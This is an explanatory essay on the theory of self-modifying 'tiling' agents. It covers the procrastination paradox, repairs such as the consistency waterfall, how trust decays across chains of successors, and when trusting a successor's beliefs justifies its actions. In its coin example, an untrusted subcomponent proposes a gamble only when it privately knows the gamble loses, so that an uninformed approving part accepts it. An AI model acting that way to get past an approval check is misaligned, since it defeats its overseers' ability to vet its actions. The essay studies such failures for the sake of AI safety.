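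A computable sequence with the corresponding trust does exist for Σ₁ sentences, which have the form "there is an m with some property a computer can check". These theories prove no false Σ₁ sentences. "Some later agent presses" becomes a Σ₁ sentence if each agent searches for a proof only up to a fixed limit, such as 2ⁿ symbols for agent n, and presses if it finds none. Step 1 still works, so each Tₙ proves Later(n). Since Later(n) is now a Σ₁ sentence, it must be true for every n, so infinitely many agents press. There are proofs that these agents could wait, but they reach the limit before finding one.

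A commenter on the workshop results noticed that the theorem assumes that arithmetic can define the sequence of theories, because the formula Press could not otherwise refer to them. This restriction hardly matters for agents that have to compute which theory to use. It is not needed for trust in a richer class of sentences, which begin "for every set of numbers". *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (2018) proves that no infinite sequence of sound theories, computable or not, has this stronger kind of trust at every step.

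### The paradox for probabilities

Replacing proof with high probability does not remove the paradox. Fallenstein and Soares report that the paradox arises in Christiano's probabilistic system in almost the same form as in proof-based systems. They cite a 2014 note by Fallenstein on procrastination in probabilistic logic.

A version of the paradox follows directly from outer reflection. Suppose all the agents use the same coherent assignment P, and each presses if it is less than 90% confident that a later agent will. The diagonal lemma again provides a suitable formula:

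Press(n) ↔ P('Later(n)') < 0.9.

Suppose that P(Later(n)) is below 0.9 for some n.

1. Later(n+1) implies Later(n), so P(Later(n+1)) is also below 0.9.
2. By outer reflection, P gives probability 1 to P('Later(n+1)') < 0.9, and therefore to agent n+1 pressing the button.
3. If agent n+1 presses, Later(n) is true. So P(Later(n)) = 1, which contradicts the supposition.

P(Later(n)) is therefore at least 0.9 for every n. All the agents are confident enough to wait, so none presses. If an agent doubted that anyone would press later, it would know that the next agent had the same doubt and that the next agent would therefore press, so it would have no reason to doubt.

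Demanding more confidence doesn't help, because the argument works equally well with 0.999 in place of 0.9. The argument uses only coherence and approximate knowledge of P's own values, the properties that made Christiano's assignment attractive. It doesn't assume that the agents trust their beliefs to be true. If P(Later(n)) is above 0.9 for every n, P also gives probability 0 to each particular agent pressing, which is another case where countable additivity fails.

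### The paradox for reflective oracles

A reflective oracle answers whether a program outputs 1 with more than a given probability, even if the program consults the same oracle. If the program outputs 1 with exactly the given probability, the oracle may answer at random. Researchers derived reflective oracles from Christiano's logic, so one might expect agents that use them to procrastinate too.

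Let Aᵢ be a program that outputs 1 if agent i presses the button, and Bᵢ a program that outputs 1 if agent i or any later agent presses it. Agent i consults the oracle about Bᵢ₊₁. It must press if the probability of a later press is below 1, and may press or not if that probability is 1.

Running Bᵢ directly would require running Bᵢ₊₁, then Bᵢ₊₂, without end, so Bᵢ instead uses the oracle to produce a random bit that is 1 with the right probability. It asks whether this probability is above 0.5, then tosses a coin. On heads, it outputs 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". On tails, it asks about 0.75 after a "yes" or 0.25 after a "no", tosses again, and continues in this way. It therefore outputs the first binary digit of the probability half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and so on, which makes the chance of a 1 equal to the probability.

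Suppose Bᵢ outputs 1 with probability below 1. Then Bᵢ₊₁ does too, because a press by agent i+1 or later also counts for Bᵢ. Agent i must then press, so Bᵢ outputs 1 with probability 1, which contradicts the assumption. Every Bᵢ therefore outputs 1 with probability 1.

This leaves every agent free to press or not. If none of them presses, Bᵢ still outputs 1 because Bᵢ₊₁ does, Bᵢ₊₁ outputs 1 because Bᵢ₊₂ does, and so on. The oracle's answers are consistent with one another even though the press they predict never happens. They are equally consistent with every agent pressing, so the oracle permits procrastination but doesn't force it. In Christiano's logic, the rule with a 90% threshold forces every agent to wait. The two cases also define a later press differently. Bᵢ refers to Bᵢ₊₁, so a circular prediction can support itself, while Later(n) directly states that an agent with a higher number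 presses.

### Does the paradox matter if chains are finite?

In a finite chain, the last agent has nobody to leave the task to, so it presses the button. The earlier agents may all wait, but they are right to expect a press. The button also gets pressed in an infinite world if the first agent starts a countdown that its successors have to continue. Some readers therefore doubted that the paradox reveals a problem worth solving. Many methods of reasoning fail when time is infinite, and no real chain of machines will be infinite.

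Defenders of the problem reply that a person sees at once, even in the infinite case, that the way to get the button pressed is to press it now. A formal model that misses this, they say, leaves out some part of good reasoning, which we should understand before relying on the model elsewhere. One of the doubters understood this reply but still found it hard to worry about infinite decision problems. The theorem gives the defenders a stronger argument, because it means that an agent in such a chain has a theory that proves false sentences. That is a defect in the theory even if the agent never sees a button.

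Discounting could also prevent the endless delay. Suppose pressing the button is worth 1 now, 0.9 at the next step, 0.81 at the step after that, and so on. Agent 0 gets 1 by pressing immediately and at most 0.9 by waiting, so it presses immediately no matter how much it trusts its successors. A small chance at each step that the button will break has the same effect, because waiting makes a successful press less likely.

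The important condition is that utility is continuous, meaning that sufficiently late events make only a small difference to the total. Fallenstein suggested restricting reflective oracles to utility functions of this kind and then proving that agents using them choose well. A fixed discount rate doesn't always make utility continuous. If the reward for pressing doubles at every step, a 10% discount still leaves each delay worthwhile. There is then no best time to press, so even an agent with perfect knowledge of its successors would have no best choice.

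Continuity also restricts what an agent can value. The participant who worked out the oracle version asked whether, for some number of steps t, a wonderful civilisation that dies after t steps is almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. Continuity implies that such a t exists, because the two histories differ only after step t. Someone who thinks that survival without end is much better than survival to any fixed date therefore cannot accept discounting as just a technical fix.

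### Model polymorphism and the consistency waterfall

Two proof-based repairs avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the paradox, according to *Vingean Reflection*. Neither needs discounting.

Model polymorphism adds a symbol κ, standing for an unspecified whole number, to a theory that all the agents share. When a successor proves φ, an agent may conclude φ only with κ lowered by 1, and only if κ is above 0. Suppose each agent has to prove that some agent will press within κ steps from now. The proof has to hold for every value of κ, including 0, and when κ is 0 an agent must press now. This provides the base case missing from the button story. An agent therefore can't prove that waiting is acceptable, so it presses.

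*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) uses a related device for an infinite chain of agents, with symbols κ₀, κ₁, κ₂, … and axioms that make each one 1 more than the next. Together, the axioms make κ₀ larger than every ordinary number. But a single proof can use only finitely many of them, and ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite set of these axioms.

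The consistency waterfall weakens Herreshoff's sequence so that each theory proves only that the next is consistent. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, defines

Tₙ = PA + "if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent",

where ψ(n) means that n is not the code of a ZFC proof of a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, PA proves ψ(n) for each particular n by checking that one number. Tₙ therefore proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. But PA cannot prove ψ(n) for all n at once, since that would prove ZFC consistent. This prevents the contradiction that arises when every theory in a sequence trusts the next for the same general reason.

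Will Sawin correctly guessed that the definition determines the theories, even though it looks circular because each theory refers to the next. That is, if PA proves that two computable lists both satisfy the definition, it also proves that their theories are equivalent. This is another form of Löb's theorem.

To prove the theories consistent, suppose first that ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest code of a ZFC proof of a contradiction. PA can then refute ψ(n), so the extra axiom in Tₙ adds nothing, and Tₙ is equivalent to PA. Tₙ₋₁ is equivalent to PA plus the consistency of PA, and so on down to T₀. ZFC proves all of these theories consistent. This argument can be carried out in ZFC, so ZFC proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent. If T₀ were in fact inconsistent, ZFC would prove that it is, and would therefore prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem would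 make ZFC inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. An inconsistency in any later theory would also make the one before it inconsistent, because the earlier theory would prove the later one both inconsistent and consistent. By induction, all the theories are consistent, so their extra axioms are true and the theories are sound.

For some goals, it is enough for Tₙ to prove that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proves that the world will never be destroyed, but it is destroyed at time t. If a computer can simulate the world, running the simulation up to t gives a proof in PA that the world is destroyed, so Tₙ₊₁ would prove a contradiction. Since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, Tₙ also proves that if Tₙ₊₁ proves the world will never be destroyed, it never will be. This reasoning doesn't work for "some agent will press the button", because no finite simulation can show that nobody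 ever will.

So the waterfall can handle a civilisation that is supposed to last for ever without discounting its future. It cannot directly handle goals with no deadline, but discounting makes some of these possible to handle. Fallenstein and Soares show that if the utilities and the discounting are computable fractions, "this action is at least as good as the fallback" becomes a statement that a finite calculation would refute if it were false. An agent using the waterfall can then trust a successor's proof of that statement. The December workshop also produced "Fallenstein's monster", a hybrid of the two repairs, for goals that do not obviously have the form the waterfall needs.

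Every theory in the waterfall proves everything the next one proves, and more. A commenter argued that an agent might as well use T₀ for everything, since it contains all the others. Fallenstein replied that the same reasoning would rule out any sound theory, because adding a statement of its consistency always gives a stronger one. An agent using T₀ also cannot approve a successor that uses T₀, but it can approve one that uses T₁. The proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength, never rises along the sequence and cannot fall infinitely often, so by this measure the theories eventually stop getting weaker.

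Under model polymorphism, an agent can approve an exact copy of itself, but only for later decisions. If it sees a copy in the same situation choose an action, which the copy must have proved safe, it still cannot rely on that proof for its own present choice. A commenter on *Vingean Reflection* thought this restriction was right. Otherwise, a reliable predictor could tell the agent that it is about to take some action, and the agent would conclude that the action must be safe and take it without anyone having checked it. He wanted some version of the agent to check every decision. The post's author replied by limiting the problem to copies that had made the decision on their own.

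*Vingean Reflection* reports no counterpart of either repair for Christiano's logic, though two participants were looking for one at the end of the later summer workshop that the post describes. The idea of adding a fixed margin ε to the inner reflection principle came from an attempt to break Fallenstein's proof. Changing only the inner principle cannot prevent the version with a 90% threshold, because that version follows from outer reflection. If outer reflection also had a margin of ε, the argument would show only that each agent's confidence in a later press is at least 0.9 − ε. Some agents' confidence could then fall below the threshold, and those agents would press, but nothing guarantees that this would happen.

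## How fast does trust decay along a chain of successors?

Any real chain of successors is finite, but the builder still needs to know how far it can trust the last agent. An agent that accepts 99% confidence in place of proof accepts some chance of error, and so does each of its successors. How much trust is left after many steps depends on the size of the errors and whether they are separate or the same one repeated.

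### A fresh risk at every step

Suppose faults are permanent and each step in a chain has probability e of producing a faulty successor if all the earlier steps went well. The probability that the chain is still free of faults after n steps is then (1−e)ⁿ.

| Risk per step | After 100 steps | After a million | After a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.37 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 in a million | 0.9999 | 0.37 | almost 0 |
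| 1 in 100 billion | almost 1 | 0.99999 | 0.99 |

In the middle row, "almost 0" is a decimal point followed by 434 zeros before the first other digit.

The figure of one in 100 billion comes from Muehlhauser's (2013) interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*. Fallenstein said that if an AI rewrites itself billions of times, a risk below this figure at each rewrite would be enough for a 99% chance of success, though not strictly necessary. For a billion rewrites, it is enough even if the failures are related, because the probability of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities. A higher risk per rewrite could also give a 99% chance of success, because related failures can overlap.

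The formula assumes that nobody repairs a fault. Yudkowsky had argued that if each self-modification carries any fresh risk, failure is nearly certain over a billion of them. A commenter objected that the fourth or tenth version of a program might find a mistake that its designers had missed. If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of introducing a fault and a one-in-a-hundred chance of repairing an existing one, then in the long run the chain is free of faults about 99.99% of the time.

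One reply was that the fault may lie in the part of the program that identifies faults. Another distinguished faults in competence from changes of goal. A muddled program might well correct itself and become a consistent agent, but nothing would return it to its original goal rather than some other. This seems right to me about goals, since an agent whose goal has changed has no reason to regard the change as a mistake. The formula is therefore too pessimistic for ordinary bugs but may be about right for changes of goal.

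### Belief about another agent's belief

Trust can also decay when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose a builder is 99% sure that its successor will be at least 99% confident of φ, and would adopt the successor's probability on learning it. The builder's own probability for φ is then at least 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. If the successor's confidence depends in the same way on a third agent's, the bound falls to about 0.97. With a hundred layers, it falls to about 0.37. An agent that can only add the errors together, as in D2′, has no guarantee after a hundred layers.

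These numbers are lower bounds on what the builder can infer. It may have a better argument if it can reason directly about the hundredth agent, without going through the other ninety-nine.

Under D3′, each layer of belief about the agent's own present beliefs requires a little extra error, but the agent can halve the amount each time and keep the total as small as it likes.

### One flaw for the whole chain

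Now suppose that every agent in the chain acts only on proofs in the same theory T, and hands over only to agents that do the same. Let S be the statement that whatever T proves about the agents' actions is true. The builder can prove that if S holds, every action by every agent in the chain will achieve the goal. If the builder gives S a probability of 0.99, it can be at least 99% confident in the whole chain, whether the chain has seven agents or a billion.

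*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that presented Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, describes this as the attraction of proofs. If the axioms are true, a proof adds no significant independent risk at each step. The aim is to keep the total risk from growing with the number of rewrites, though the post disclaims any hope of absolute safety.

Hardware does add fresh risks, since a cosmic ray can flip a bit in a correct program. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Fallenstein proposed proving what the program does on an ideal computer, then using error correction to make a real one very likely to behave the same way. If three copies vote and each fails independently with probability one in a million, the probability that a majority fails is about three in a trillion, which is below the limit of one in 100 billion for a chain of a billion steps.

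By Löb's theorem, the builder cannot prove S, but here it only needs to find S probable. Christiano's assignment gives probability 0 to R, the statement of its own reliability, so R cannot serve as S. An inductor over PA does give the consistency of PA a positive probability in the limit, but consistency is a weaker claim than S.

One commenter pointed out that if a design flaw is what spoils self-modifications, their failures are not independent, because the design either has the flaw or doesn't. A run of good steps is then evidence against the flaw, at least if the flaw would show up often. Suppose a flaw has a probability of 0.01 and would spoil each step with probability 0.5. After ten good steps, its probability is about one in 100,000. If the flaw would spoil only one step in a billion, its probability would stay at about 0.01 after ten good steps.

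The descending sequence of theories for proof-based agents has a shared doubt too. If T0 is sound, then so are all the theories above it. An agent that starts with T7 therefore has only one doubt across its seven rewrites, and the same is true of an agent that starts a billion levels up and makes a billion rewrites. So for a chain of known length, the Löbian obstacle forces successors to use weaker theories but need not reduce confidence. With a fresh risk of 1% per step, the number of rewrites is unlimited, but confidence falls to 0.93 after seven.

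### When an endless chain keeps its trust

If the risk at step i is eᵢ, the probability that an endless chain never fails is the infinite product (1−e₁)(1−e₂)(1−e₃)…. If every risk is below 1, this product is positive exactly when the risks have a finite sum.

The product is always at least 1 minus the sum of the risks. If eᵢ = 0.01 × 2⁻ⁱ, the sum is 0.01, so the chain always keeps at least 99% of its trust. If the sum is finite but not below 1, the risks after some step sum to less than 1, so the product over those later steps is positive. The early steps only multiply it by a positive number, so the whole product is positive too. Since 1−x is never more than exp(−x), the product is at most exp(−sum), which is 0 if the sum is infinite.

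The probability of survival can tend to 0 even if the risks at successive steps also tend to 0. With risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the probability of surviving n steps is 1/(n+1).

In a discussion under Armstrong's post on Löb's theorem, the reader who had objected to adding errors in D2′ thought that the difference between adding and multiplying was important. He said that infinitely many errors can add up to less than any chosen amount, but infinitely many factors between 0 and 1 can only multiply to 0. If he had been right, no endless chain with a new risk at every step could keep any trust.

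Another commenter answered with the factors exp(−1/2ⁿ). Multiplying them adds the exponents, which have a finite sum, so the product is positive. A further counterexample starts from a decreasing sequence that tends to 1, such as 2, 3/2, 4/3, 5/4, …. Dividing each term by the one before gives the factors 3/4, 8/9, 15/16, …, all below 1. When these are multiplied, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the latest term divided by the first, so the product tends to 1/2.

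If the product is positive, the product of all the factors after the nth must approach 1 as n grows. The objector had reasoned that it must equal 1. He accepted the correction and agreed that infinitely many probabilities below 1 can have a product as close to 1 as we like.

Even when the total risk is finite, later agents must be very reliable. If the risks never increase along the chain and add up to at most 0.01, the risk at step n can be at most 0.01/n, because the n−1 risks before it are at least as large. At the billionth step this limit is one in 100 billion, the same figure as in the interview, so every such schedule must fall to that level by then. If the risk at step i is 0.01 × 2⁻ⁱ, it does so by step 30.

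In the discussion of self-modifying AI, one participant proposed successive risks of 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, for a total below 2%. Another asked how supposedly independent risks could drop like that, and thought it implausible that outside help would arrive in time. The first replied that China's economy had come to grow fairly reliably after a long stagnation, and that he expected an AI's goals to become more stable in a similar way. The analogy doesn't establish how fast the risks would fall, though, and the example of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 shows that failure can still be certain even if stability keeps growing.

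Jacob Steinhardt suggested using martingales, random processes whose expected next value equals their present value. Fallenstein proposed a possible interpretation in which a number X between 0 and 1 measures the state of the chain, and 0 means permanent failure. The agents only take steps for which the expected next value of X is at least its present value, which makes X a submartingale. The expected value of X therefore never falls below its starting value. Since X is never more than 1, its expected value is also at most the probability that X is above 0. The probability that the chain never fails is therefore at least the starting value of X.

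The risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … from the counterexample fit this description. X starts at 1/2, the probability of surviving the whole chain. If the first step succeeds, X rises to 2/3, then to 3/4 after the second, and so on. The first step succeeds with probability 3/4, and 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, so the expected value of X does not change. Each risk is offset by a lower remaining risk if the step succeeds. At X = 0.99, an agent may take a 1% risk of failure only if success would bring X to 1, after which the rule allows no further risk. This corresponds to a shared flaw that appears either immediately or never.

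Fallenstein thought that this mostly restated the problem, because it requires that the failures not be independent but gives no way to arrange this. Steinhardt replied that the restatement suggests a rule: an agent should accept a risk only when it expects to gain information that lowers later risks. I think both are right. The rule is sensible, but nobody in the discussion said how an agent would measure X.

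### The game with one bad move, played with probabilities

The game of Quit, Continue and Explode originally involved only proofs. For illustration, we can let its agents use probabilities. Suppose Aₙ gives probability d to the next agent exploding, and otherwise expects every later agent to continue. Continuing then yields 2¹⁻ⁿ with probability 1−d and 2⁻ⁿ − 10 with probability d, so its expected payoff is

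2⁻ⁿ(2 − d) − 10d.

Quitting yields 0. With a fixed doubt of d = 0.001, the expected loss from an explosion is 0.01. A₇ continues because it still has about 0.0156 to gain, but A₈ has only about 0.0078 to gain, so it quits.

If A₇ can foresee this, it expects to collect only 2⁻⁷, about 0.0078, before A₈ either quits or explodes. That is less than the expected loss of 0.01, so A₇ quits as well. The quitting stops there, because A₆ collects 0.0156 even if A₇ quits.

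This is still far better than the game with proofs, where the first agent could quit. Here, A₀ gets about 1.98 out of a possible 2 if nobody explodes.

The largest doubt that Aₙ can tolerate is about 2¹⁻ⁿ/10. It halves at every stage because the stake halves while the possible loss stays at 10. For A₀ the limit is 0.18, after a small correction for the payment it gets anyway. It falls to 0.0016 for A₇, 0.0008 for A₈ and two in ten million for A₂₀. These limits add up to less than 0.4, so if every agent's doubt is small enough for it to continue, the doubts have a finite sum.

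A shared flaw can stop the game even though its probability counts only once for the whole chain. Suppose the agents explode only if PA is inconsistent, that they give this a probability of one in a trillion, and that nothing they observe changes that probability. On the optimistic assumption that all later agents continue, A₃₇ continues and A₃₈ quits, because the stake has become too small to justify the same risk.

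The outcome is different if the agents can learn from survival. Suppose a shared flaw has probability 0.01 and makes each agent explode with probability one half. By Aₙ's turn, n agents could have exploded and none has, which lowers the probability of the flaw to about 0.01 × 2⁻ⁿ. The expected loss from all future explosions is then at most about 0.1 × 2⁻ⁿ. This is less than the 2⁻ⁿ that Aₙ receives for continuing, so every agent continues.

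### What logical inductors provide

A logical inductor can trust a distant later self without going through the days in between. Its self-trust theorem relates day n to a later day f(n), and f may be another such function applied k times, for any fixed k. The theorem therefore covers all k steps at once, and the errors from separate steps do not accumulate.

The guarantee holds for each k in the limit as n grows, but the day from which the error stays below, say, 0.01 may come later for longer chains. The theorem allows the error on day 1,000 to be below 0.01 for five steps ahead but not for fifty. It doesn't guarantee a day from which the inductor trusts all its later selves equally well.

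The length of the chain can grow with n. For example, n steps of one day each lead from day n to day 2n, and f(n) = 2n is a permitted function. So the theorem covers long chains if a program can compute their last day quickly enough. An endless chain has no last day, and applying the theorem to each link does not bound the total error, because the theorem shows only that the error of each link tends to 0, and the errors could still have an infinite sum.

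Trusting the last day's probabilities also doesn't justify trusting irreversible decisions made on earlier days, because the theorem limits the chance of a confident mistake only for each decision separately.

### Could ordinary reasoning survive a billion self-modifications?

Steinhardt and Fallenstein argued about what these numbers mean in practice in the comments on Muehlhauser's post *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, which presented Christiano's logic as an overdue discovery. Steinhardt doubted that the Löbian obstacle mattered much for real systems. He said that people predict their own and others' behaviour reasonably well without running into Löb's theorem.

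Fallenstein answered with a thought experiment in which a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain tries to make itself far more intelligent, while keeping its values, through billions of mostly small changes. It checks each change by careful but imperfect human reasoning. She expected that the emulation would either end up broken or with very different values, or work out how much confidence each change required, realize it could not be that confident, and stop long before the billionth change. The only way she knew for a person to become confident enough was to have a computer check formal proofs.

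She thought that human reasoning doesn't run into Löb's theorem but is too unreliable for so many steps. She asked Steinhardt whether he believed that some form of reasoning closer to the human kind could avoid the theorem and still be safe enough. He said that this was essentially his view, with some hedges.

Steinhardt also described how a program could check changes to itself without any general trust in proofs. Before replacing the part of itself that chooses actions, the program could sort the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, list every move from one group to another that the new part might cause, and check them all. This would work only for replacements simple enough to analyse, but the program could limit its proposals to those. Alternatively, it could require a proof of safety for every proposed change.

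Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work had started by requiring a proof of safety, and that this requirement leads to the Löbian obstacle. She also doubted that checking cases could establish the safety of distant descendants. The first program has to judge whether its millionth descendant will be safe, even though a far cleverer program will design that descendant using principles the first doesn't know. It can only argue in general terms that safe programs build safe programs. This is the Vingean principle again, and a strong argument against relying on checking cases.

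Testing cannot easily supply the missing confidence. One participant in a discussion of the tiling paper noted that some statistical methods give failure probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The reply was that this works only for special mathematical problems, where each trial has, say, an independent 50% chance of exposing a faulty object. In that case, 37 trials bring the chance of missing a fault below one in 100 billion. In general, showing that failures are rarer than one in 100 billion takes hundreds of billions of tests without a failure, all drawn from the conditions the system will later meet. Fallenstein similarly told Muehlhauser that nobody can simulate how an early rewrite will turn out once the AI has spread through the solar system.

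The arithmetic supports Fallenstein as long as each change carries an independent risk of failure. Steinhardt's idea about martingales is a fair reply to the further claim that only proof is enough, because the changes need to share their failures, and proof is one way to achieve that. Neither of them had a worked example of another way.

The assumed number of self-modifications, a billion, also matters. A participant in the discussion of the tiling paper suggested that people modify themselves constantly without losing their goals. When someone replied that people do not make billions of self-modifications in sequence, he asked why an AI would need to. He was told that the paper was meant to make a start on a hard problem with a simple model, but not why an AI would need so many changes. If a thousand changes were enough, a risk of one in 100,000 at each would keep the total risk below 1%.

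## Does trusting a successor's beliefs justify trusting its actions?

The risks that add up along a chain of successors can arise without errors in any agent's beliefs. An agent can have reasonable probabilities and still act badly if something else influences which action it takes. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this problem, which is unrelated to Löb's theorem, in section 7 of their 2013 paper on tiling agents, where they moved from proofs to expected payoffs.

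### A coin and an untrusted adviser

Proof is monotonic, meaning that if T proves φ, then T with any added axiom still proves φ. Probability is not monotonic, because new facts can lower it. For example, a patient may have a 95% chance of tolerating a drug, but a much lower chance once we learn of an allergy.

This is why the design with a fallback policy could safely act on proposals from a component its designers did not fully trust. A valid proof from true axioms guarantees the result, whatever other information the component has.

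Now suppose the successor approves any action whose expected payoff is at least $20. A gamble pays $50 if a fair coin lands heads and $10 if it lands tails, so its expected payoff is $30. But an untrusted part of the successor sees how the coin landed and proposes the gamble only on tails. The part that approves proposals has not seen the coin, so it approves the gamble every time, and every approved gamble pays $10.

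Suppose that the successor gets a safe $20 whenever it does not gamble. It would get $20 by ignoring the proposals and always taking the safe payment, and $30 by always gambling. When the untrusted part makes the proposals, the successor gets $10 on tails and $20 on heads, an average of $15, so it would do better with no proposals.

The approving part has made no mistake about the coin, given what it knows. But its estimate of $30 uses less information than the proposing part had, and the proposal itself is evidence about the information it lacks. If the proposing part always makes the proposal on tails and also makes it on some fraction r of heads, the chance of heads given a proposal is r/(1+r). The gamble is then worth $20 or more only if r is at least one third.

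This is possible even if the builder satisfies Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's equation for trust, under which a builder that learns its successor's probability adopts it. In the coin case, the approving part gives heads a probability of one half, and a builder that learned only that probability would be right to adopt it. If the builder also learned that the successor had gambled, it would have to give heads probability 0.

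### Should the successor take its own choice into account?

One objection is that the successor is reasoning badly, because it should evaluate the gamble on the assumption that it will take it. If it understands its own design, it can work out that it gambles only on tails. The gamble is then worth $10 and fails the test.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff replied that the successor would then have to know its action before deciding on it, which would leave it nothing to decide. Whether it gambles depends on the result of the test, so when the test begins, it does not yet know that it will gamble.

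The successor could instead suppose that it gambles and work out what the gamble would then be worth. It can do this without knowing its action in advance. But if it rejects the gamble as a result, "I gamble" has probability 0, and the conditional probability it used to reject the gamble no longer has a definite value, as happened with Christiano's assignment.

### Making every relevant fact an observation

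Yudkowsky and Herreshoff fixed this by assuming that the successor observes every variable relevant to the payoff and assigns probability 1 to each observation. When the coin lands tails, the approving part now gives tails probability 1, values the gamble at $10 and rejects it. The proposing part can no longer exploit private knowledge. Approval becomes as safe as it was with proofs, because no unobserved fact could overturn it.

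They called this a hack, partly because it rules out indirect evidence. Suppose the successor cannot see the coin but hears a report from a witness who is right 90% of the time. The successor has observed the report, but the payoff depends on the coin, which it has not observed. Nearly everything an agent knows about the world outside its sensors is indirect in this way.

The repair also doesn't let a builder assign prior probabilities to what its successor will observe. Before the toss, for example, the builder cannot say that its successor has an even chance of seeing heads. A successor that sees the coin and then chooses well gets $50 on heads and the safe $20 on tails, for an average of $35. Without seeing the coin, the best it can do is gamble every time for an average of $30, so seeing the coin is worth up to $5. The builder cannot calculate this value without the probabilities of heads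 and tails. It can only check that the successor would act acceptably in each case.

### When trust in beliefs is enough

The $35 successor shows that relying on another agent's better information can be entirely reasonable. Let X and Y be the payoffs of two actions, and let x and y be the successor's later estimates of them. Suppose that if the builder learned x and y, it would adopt them as its own estimates. If the successor takes the action with the higher estimate, the builder expects a payoff of

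E(max(x, y)).

The larger of x and y is never below x, so its expected value is at least E(x), which equals the builder's present estimate of X. The same holds for Y. The builder therefore expects the successor's choice to be at least as good as either action it could fix in advance.

Philosophers have studied a similar step from belief to decision. I. J. Good argued in 1967 that a rational agent should expect to do at least as well by looking at free evidence before deciding as by ignoring it. Dorst's *Evidence* defends a principle of trusting the evidence, on the ground that what the evidence supports is likely to be true, and shows that this principle holds exactly when evidence has value in Good's sense.

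Logical inductors come close to meeting the condition on x and y. Their self-trust covers any weight w that depends continuously on later prices, and it applies to estimates of quantities as well as to probabilities of sentences:

Eₙ(X × w) ≈ Eₙ(x × w).

Let w rise linearly from 0 when x = y to 1 when x = y + δ, and suppose the later self takes the action whose payoff is X with probability w and the other action with probability 1 − w. By its own estimates, it loses at most δ/4 compared with always taking the better action. On day n, the inductor therefore expects this softened choice to do at least as well as the better fixed action, minus δ/4 and an error that tends to 0 as n grows.

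So for two actions with payoffs fixed in advance, the self-trust of inductors extends to choices. The argument doesn't cover the coin case because it requires the weight to depend on the later prices, and the untrusted part's proposals depend on the coin. An inductor's prices would eventually reflect any easily computed pattern in the proposals, but that doesn't protect it against a part with a separate sensor or much more computing time.

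The error also has to be small compared with what is at stake. If payoffs far in the future count for less and less, the difference between a good and a bad choice on day n also tends to 0, so every choice becomes "approximately as good" as any other. A useful result has to rescale the payoffs so that the difference between actions does not vanish, and then show that the errors still tend to 0.

A successor usually has more than two actions to choose from. It may think of actions that the builder never considered, and the proposal it acts on may be selected from a very large number. Suppose that for each of 1,000 possible actions, there is a 0.1% chance that the successor wrongly believes the action is good. If the selection has nothing to do with these mistakes, the chance of acting on one is 0.1%. If the proposer looks for them, it finds at least one about 63% of the time, assuming the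 mistakes are independent.

All of this concerns an inductor and its own later self. The page *Abram Demski* from MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, describes a project on when one inductor should trust another. One inductor represents human progress in science and philosophy, and the other progress by AI.

### What else the builder would have to assume

Alex Appel (2018), in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, set out conditions under which an agent that maximises expected payoff would have no reason to replace itself with another kind of agent. At each step, Appel's agent chooses an action and the program that will choose next, and it evaluates each action by supposing that it takes that action. Logical inductors might meet some of the conditions in the limit, but the argument needs them to hold exactly.

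One condition is that "I take an action" has the same expected payoff as the particular action the agent will take. The builder needs this because it knows only that its successor will take whichever action looks best. The condition fails for some agents in a game of matching pennies against a perfect predictor. Suppose an agent works out after each loss that the other move would have won. It comes to value heads and tails at 0.5 each, but it values "I make a move" at 0 because it always loses. An agent that evaluates each move assuming it makes that move values heads, tails and "I make a move" at 0, so it meets the condition.

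Demski and colleagues make a related assumption in their work on trust, by which they mean having no wish to modify a later decision-maker. They assume that the agent expects its later choice to be at least as valuable as the best available action, even though it doesn't yet know which action that is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle. A builder with ordinary uncertainty about its successor's abilities would not have this expectation.

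The environment must also be fair, meaning that learning which action the agent takes does not lower that action's expected payoff. A commenter thought this followed automatically if payoffs depend only on actions. Appel replied that the environment might contain a built-in prediction of what this particular agent does and penalise the predicted action. The payoff would still depend on the action, since a different action would score better, but the agent would have a reason to become a different kind of agent. This seems to limit what any result of this kind could guarantee, since an environment can always be set up to penalise agents for keeping their design.

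Appel also assumed that the agent can find out what any rival program would do next and copy it. Suppose the environment rewards a "hamster dance". The agent is fairly sure of the steps, and another program would perform them perfectly. If the agent can compute that program's next move, it can make the same move and keep its own way of deciding. If it can't, it may do better to hand control to that program, even in a fair environment.

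The last condition is the closest to the coin case. If U is the total payoff and φ is some fact, it requires

E_now(E_later(U) | φ) = E_now(U | φ).

Appel called this "emphatically false in general". Suppose φ is "the untrusted part proposes the gamble". If the approving part accepts without learning anything from the proposal, its later estimate is $30, but the present estimate given φ is $10. The equation becomes plausible if the later agent is certain to know whether φ is true. Appel needed the equation only where φ specifies which action the agent has just taken, which the next version can observe.

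One commenter objected that a logical inductor never becomes certain of a true sentence that its base theory cannot prove. Appel replied that the condition was meant for facts that are settled by the next day. The commenter also asked whether the ordinary form of self-trust, without φ, would be enough. It would not, because the argument assumes from the start that the agent has taken a certain action, and must carry that assumption back to the earlier agent's estimates. Appel later reported less confidence that the condition would hold for every φ. It probably also fails if the later agent has discarded information that the present one has.

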